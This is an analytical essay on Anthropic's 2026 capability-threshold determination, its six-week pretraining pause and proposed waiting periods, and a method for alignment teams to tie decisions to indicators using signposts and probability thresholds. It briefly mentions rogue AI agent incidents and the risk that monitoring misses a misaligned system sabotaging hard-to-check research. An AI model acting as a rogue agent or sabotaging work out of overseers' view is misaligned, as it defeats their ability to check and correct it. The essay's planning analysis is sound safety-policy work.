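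Relying on forecasts is still sensible, because by the time a new model's scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the speed-up is already finished. Anthropic had just admitted to noticing one acceleration too late. It deserves credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have cited the uncertainty and waited, although a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. But a company that relies on forecasts could make its decision earlier or later without contradicting any published data.

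### What meeting the threshold required

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's plans are to:

- carry out ambitious research on defending against the world's best-equipped attackers;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble;
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their inner workings;
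- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports on all this and have at least one outside expert review them.

Most of this work was meant to be under way before the threshold was reached. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, the company completed the goal on finding ways around its safeguards. The test covered safeguards against biological weapons.

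The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Meeting the threshold does not automatically require a delay. Anthropic promises to delay, if needed, in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic's are worse.

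Neither situation is likely while the leading American companies are only a few months apart and keep their unreleased models secret. A company would have to know a great deal about its rivals to be sure that either applied. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

The policy also requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research even though the policy did not require it, and agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The November determination was about expected models, so it is unclear whether it triggers the review requirement before one of those models exists.

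### The November training delay

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to improve both, including the security of the files that make up the model. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

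It is hard to credit the threshold with the November delay. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei did not mention the threshold when he explained the delay, and companies can evidently pause without one. Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused training earlier in the year, before the determination. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw those pauses as a direct result of an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. The letter followed a wave of incidents with rogue AI agents.

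The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new leading model to improve future ones. Amodei also wants the law to make all companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

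| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
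| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep finding improvements for six weeks and use them when training starts. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate, but even twice that would be less than a week. The waiting period would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model, although researchers could keep using the previous one, which is usually only slightly worse.

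The pause can be judged by how much it improves security and alignment, its stated purpose, as well as by days of delay. Six weeks of good security work could help a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrived at nearly the same time. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how well the company is using the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was merely a natural gap between training runs, which can't be ruled out without the original schedule.

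### The company's defence and its critics

Anthropic's main defence of the weaker policy is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. It also says that fixed lists of protections for future models proved too rigid.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and its benefits would be great. Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by example, and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

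Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. The AI Futures Project does not expect companies to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two, and wants them to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. This would allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, development could resume, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead.

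Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy of leading by example. He argues that Anthropic, by staying in front, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers the safety standard it offers in return "woefully inadequate". Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that his proposals would gain only a few months.

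This dispute depends largely on how long it takes to make AI safe. If a few months of extra work is enough, a company can defend matching its competitors' pace while it improves protections. If it takes many years, a six-week delay makes almost no difference, and only an agreement between countries would help. Competition is also a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against clearer rules. Anthropic could have kept its lead and still promised to announce a determination publicly and explain the general reasons for it.

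### What happens if progress stalls

All the thresholds in the table of company frameworks concern AI that becomes more capable or improves faster. Under Anthropic's policy, a stall triggers no action. The company would still publish its risk reports every three to six months, because their schedule doesn't depend on new models. But the policy does not specify whether the company should use a slowdown to catch up on safety work, move its safety researchers to other projects or relax its protections.

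Hobbs and colleagues included a stall in AI progress among their OECD scenarios, and Leicht warned policymakers against relaxing during a temporary pause, but neither the scenario nor the warning commits anyone to act. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic would have to decide what to do while its staff were still arguing about whether the slowdown was real.

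## How to commit alignment decisions to indicators

A research group can write down now which result would change its plans, rather than wait for everyone to agree on whether AI progress has slowed, which may take years. This only makes sense for plans that depend on the pace of progress, and many don't. For example, people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, will need skilled colleagues and good tests at any pace.

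### Decisions that depend on the pace

The most familiar decision is how to divide effort between long research programmes and work on current models. Google DeepMind chose to focus on current models in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It could not rule out very capable AI before 2030, so it wanted an "anytime" approach, with measures a developer could put in place at short notice. It left out basic research that might take many years, though it accepted that this research could bring greater benefits.

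Training new researchers is a similar gamble, because a doctoral student who starts in late 2027 will probably finish after 2030. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) rates the value of outreach to school and college students much lower if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 than if that takes until 2035 or 2045.

A group also has to decide how far to rely on AI for alignment research. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have too little time to do the work themselves, so Google DeepMind expects to need "bootstrapping", in which each aligned system helps to align the next. This works only if the first system is aligned. Monitoring may stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but it is much less likely to catch sabotage in research that people find hard to check. The best indicators for this decision are therefore how well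 AI does alignment research and how reliably people can spot its mistakes, and a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of either.

Pressing governments for a slowdown is the hardest of these decisions to time. Advocates may lose credibility if they press too early, which Leicht warned of as the "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, and may achieve nothing if they press too late. It helps to decide separately whether to work out how countries could verify a slowdown. That work is fairly cheap and takes years, so it can start long before anyone is sure that a slowdown is necessary.

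### If language models stall

Google DeepMind considered two ways its main assumption, that current methods will remain dominant, could fail. If current methods stopped improving, much of its research would lose relevance, but so would the dangers that research was meant to prevent. The company says its approach would then fail "relatively gracefully". If a new kind of AI replaced current methods, many of the company's plans would no longer be appropriate.

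A plateau could be followed by rapid progress. Language models might stall, and a different approach might overtake them ten years later. Many people who expect language models to stall also expect something like this, so they don't see a plateau as a reason to stop worrying about AI. Leicht adds that chips would keep getting cheaper during a plateau, which could make progress explosive once someone found a better method.

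Some safety work would not carry over to a different kind of AI. Today's language models write out much of their reasoning in words, and people can read it for signs of trouble. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, called this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage. People would lose that advantage with a system that planned without words. A group that expects language models to stall should therefore put more of its effort into questions that apply to many kinds of AI, such as how training shapes a system's goals.

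Advocates of a slowdown need to know what kind of AI is improving as well as how fast. A limit on very large training runs would slow progress that depends on scale. But if the main danger is a method nobody has found yet, the limit might lead more researchers to look for it. It might also slow their search by leaving them with weaker AI assistants, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

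### Planning without knowing the pace

One answer is to plan for rapid progress because it leaves the least time. *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes that alignment researchers will make no major breakthroughs and will have to rely on roughly their current tools. It calls for AI companies to publish detailed plans for that situation so that outsiders can improve them. The best argument for this approach is that wrongly planning for fast progress is easier to correct than wrongly planning for slow progress, because slow progress leaves time to change course.

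But some work can't be rushed later. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people should spread their effort. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. That loss is small compared with the gap between someone's best project and their second best, which may be severalfold.

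The result depends heavily on the one-in-five chance. Ord published that figure in March 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's findings at Anthropic. Someone who now thinks the chance is 60% would expect the same book to keep only 40% of its value. Ord also accepts that AI safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it, than later.

In the replies to *broad timelines*, the LessWrong version of the essay, one commenter agreed that people should be very uncertain but still thought most of them should focus on the fast case, because the commenter expected this work to do little harm if AI arrived late. Another disagreed, because AI companies also use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing ahead.

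Different people can also prepare for different cases. Forethought roughly estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk of takeover by that much more to be equally valuable. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may manage this, but that funders should aim closer to 2035 because spending large sums well takes time. This division of labour is more convincing than the estimate, which is fragile. Forethought says it might have reached a different answer on another day, and the estimate leaves out how likely each date is.

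Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer measures that help at any pace of AI progress, including technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI and safety research. They would base security policy on what AI can do and aid for workers on actual job losses, though governments would need to set up the systems for delivering that aid in advance. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and language models drafted most of it under human direction.

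Choosing work that helps at any pace of AI progress is a good place to start, because it avoids a lot of argument about dates. But safety research in general fits that description, so a group with 12 researchers still has to decide how many of them should work on a project that ends in 2031.

### Assumptions and signposts

RAND developed a method for this kind of problem when the Cold War was ending and the US Army could no longer plan around a single likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

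1. List the assumptions behind a plan, and mark as important any whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Work out which of these could fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to influence whether the assumption fails.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

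For example, persuading companies to keep their models' reasoning readable is a shaping action, while developing ways to oversee models whose reasoning nobody can read is a hedging action.

The oil company Shell used signposts well in the 1980s. It was considering an expensive gas platform that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had an informal agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of their markets, and Shell worried that better relations with Moscow would end that agreement. So it identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Their rise to power was a useful signpost because Shell could see it well before prices fell.

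Dewar and colleagues wanted each signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake, with someone responsible for watching it, but few signposts are so clear. When one event is not enough to judge the assumption, planners can count it as evidence for or against it. They also need to decide how much evidence would be enough.

The next table applies the method to the five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach. The signposts and hedging actions are invented examples.

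| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods stay dominant | Two leading companies move most of their training compute to a different kind of AI | Test safety methods on other kinds of AI now |
| AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people | AI matches the best people in several fields, then gains nothing for two years | Keep training people to work without AI |
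| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive | Forecasters who disagreed in 2026 agree to within two years | Keep at least one slow research programme alive |
| AI may greatly speed up its own development | AI does most AI research for two years, and progress gets no faster | Keep safety work that doesn't depend on AI's help |
| Steady investment won't produce sudden large jumps | One model makes two years' progress with no unusual increase in compute | Test models more often during training |

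A signpost for the pace of progress needs a baseline. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose measuring progress with a public index, fitting the past trend, and checking whether new models break it. Outsiders could do this without access to a company's private tests. The suggested threshold is progress at five times the trend rate for three months. At the ECI's usual 14 points a year, that means a gain of 17.5 points in three months. Even the 13-point gain in autumn 2026 would not have qualified, so this signpost suits drastic actions better than early preparation.

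### The decision rule

Once planners have an indicator, they must decide how strong the evidence has to be before they act on it. Doctors face the same problem when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains a rule for doctors that also works well for planners.

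Let p be the probability of rapid progress. A false alarm is acting when progress turns out not to be rapid, and a miss is failing to act when it does. The cost C of each error is how much worse it is than the right choice would have been. On average,

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

cost of not acting = p × C(miss)

Acting is better when its cost is lower, which happens when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

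Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either. Both of the following cases are invented.

In the first example, a group is deciding whether to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It thinks a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm, so it should build them if the probability of rapid progress is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. It already puts that probability at 30%, so it should start building without waiting for an indicator. An indicator could still justify stopping later if it favoured slower progress by a factor of more than 1.7, which would bring the probability below 20%.

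In the second case, a group is deciding whether to close a long theory programme. A false alarm would do three times as much harm as a miss, because the group could not easily rebuild the programme. The threshold is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The group's starting probability is 50%, so it needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 to move from odds of 1 to odds of 3. An indicator that could never provide a factor of 3 is no use for this decision.

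The rule assumes that each group must act now or never. Suppose the first group could instead get a decisive answer by waiting a year. If a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit, acting now has an expected loss of 0.7. If the loss from starting a year late were a quarter of the loss from a miss, waiting would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and would be better. If it were three-quarters, waiting would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the group should act now.

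People who can't estimate how bad each mistake would be can use the rule in reverse, starting with the probability and working out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting. Nixon and colleagues consider a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They thought it wasn't, so they recommended waiting. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should act if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. At 60%, a miss only has to be more than two-thirds as bad. If both people think a miss is five times as bad, both should build the monitoring tools, even if they still disagree about the pace of progress.

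Sarma and colleagues warn that talk of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The rule has this weakness if people enter the whole cost of a catastrophe as C(miss), which should be only the expected loss that the action would prevent. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and the action would make it half a percentage point less likely, C(miss) is 5 times the cost of a false alarm and the threshold is 17%. Using the full 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

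### A commitment for 2027

A team can turn the second case into a written commitment. Suppose a university team has 12 alignment researchers, six of them on a theory programme that runs until 2031. The team gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most of its research by the end of 2029 (the fast case) and a 50% chance that it won't (the slow case).

METR's time horizon would be convenient, but it is a poor indicator here because it is weak evidence of how well AI does research that needs judgment. The team instead makes a smaller version of the fixed test of real work proposed earlier for METR or Epoch AI. The test uses 60 half-day tasks that the team's researchers have already done in their own unpublished projects, such as choosing the next experiment or finding the flaw in an argument.

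| Part | What to write down | The team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A choice that the result could change | Whether to close the theory programme and move its six researchers to work on present models |
| Indicator | One measurement and how to make it | How many of the 60 tasks the best public model of 1 November 2027 does well enough to use unchanged |
| Readings | The results that favour each side | 35 or more favours the fast case, and fewer than 20 favours the slow case |
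| Date | When the result is due | 15 December 2027 |
| Judge | People with no stake in the result | Three outside researchers, who grade AI and human work without knowing which is which |
| Action | What happens after each result | 35 or more: close the programme by March 2028. 20–34: continue and test again in June. Under 20: continue and take on two doctoral students |
| Fallback | What happens without a usable result | If a trial in January 2027 shows the tasks are too easy, write harder ones by June. If there is still no usable result in December, continue the programme |

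The team also has to record how likely it thinks each result is in each case. Its estimates should allow for bad luck and for not knowing exactly what either case implies about the test.

| Tasks passed | Chance in the fast case | Chance in the slow case | Bayes factor | Probability of the fast case afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or more | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| 20–34 | 35% | 35% | 1 | 50% |
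| Fewer than 20 | 15% | 55% | 0.27 | 21% |

Only the top result takes the team past 75%. If the January trial leads the team to write harder tasks, it has to estimate these chances again before the real test.

The same rule determines the fallback. Without new evidence, the probability stays at 50%, which is below the threshold, so the programme continues. The group with the monitoring tools would need the opposite fallback, because its starting probability is already above its threshold. Having a fallback matters most for indicators that depend on a company's private data, because the company may not publish it.

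Public models may also be well behind the best private ones. The team can allow for this, for example by expecting a slightly lower score in the fast case. It could also agree in advance to accept a result from an unreleased model if the outside judges ran the test.

### How a commitment can fail

Companies can tune models to a well-known test. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and that OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which it had paid for. A private test with no prize or publicity gives companies little reason to cheat. A bigger worry is that team members on the theory programme might choose tasks that AI is bad at, so someone outside the programme should pick the 60 tasks at random from a longer list. The January trial should use different tasks, so that the real ones don't reach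 a company's servers before November.

Signals can also arrive too late, as when Anthropic noticed an acceleration only afterwards. To avoid this, a team can count backwards from the date its action must be complete. If researchers need 12 months to become useful in a new area, and testing takes two months, a team that must be ready by the end of 2029 has to start its last useful test by the end of October 2028. If the indicator usually trails real ability by six months, the deadline moves to the end of April 2028. If no indicator can arrive in time, the team has to decide using its current probability estimate.

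No list of indicators covers everything. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to ask what could happen rather than what will, and to be slow to rule out unlikely events. Their example of an event planners might have ruled out was the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe. A commitment can include a clause that lets any two team members call a review within two weeks if something unexpected happens. The review should not trigger any action automatically, because nobody will have worked out the right response in advance.

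Sarma and colleagues object more generally to automatic "trip wires". They recommend concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they don't want triggers to dictate the response, because thresholds are hard to specify and the right response depends on circumstances. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. That may only show that hardly anyone had committed in advance to respond.

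Their worry about being locked in is still reasonable, especially for actions that are hard to reverse. Hiring two students can follow automatically from a result, but before closing a programme, the team could give its director a month to overrule the result by writing an explanation that the outside judges can read. The written explanation makes this exception much harder to abuse than a general right to reconsider.

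Finally, planners may count the same evidence twice when one strong model raises both METR's time horizon and the ECI. If each result has a Bayes factor of 3 by itself, it is tempting to multiply them and get 9. The correct calculation is

combined factor = factor for the first result × factor for the second, given the first

If the second result was nearly certain once the first was known, its factor might be only 1.2, for a combined factor of 3.6. From even odds, that gives a probability of 78% instead of 90%. A group with a threshold of 85% would act on the wrong calculation when it should have waited. Several signposts are still useful, because one may show a change that another misses.
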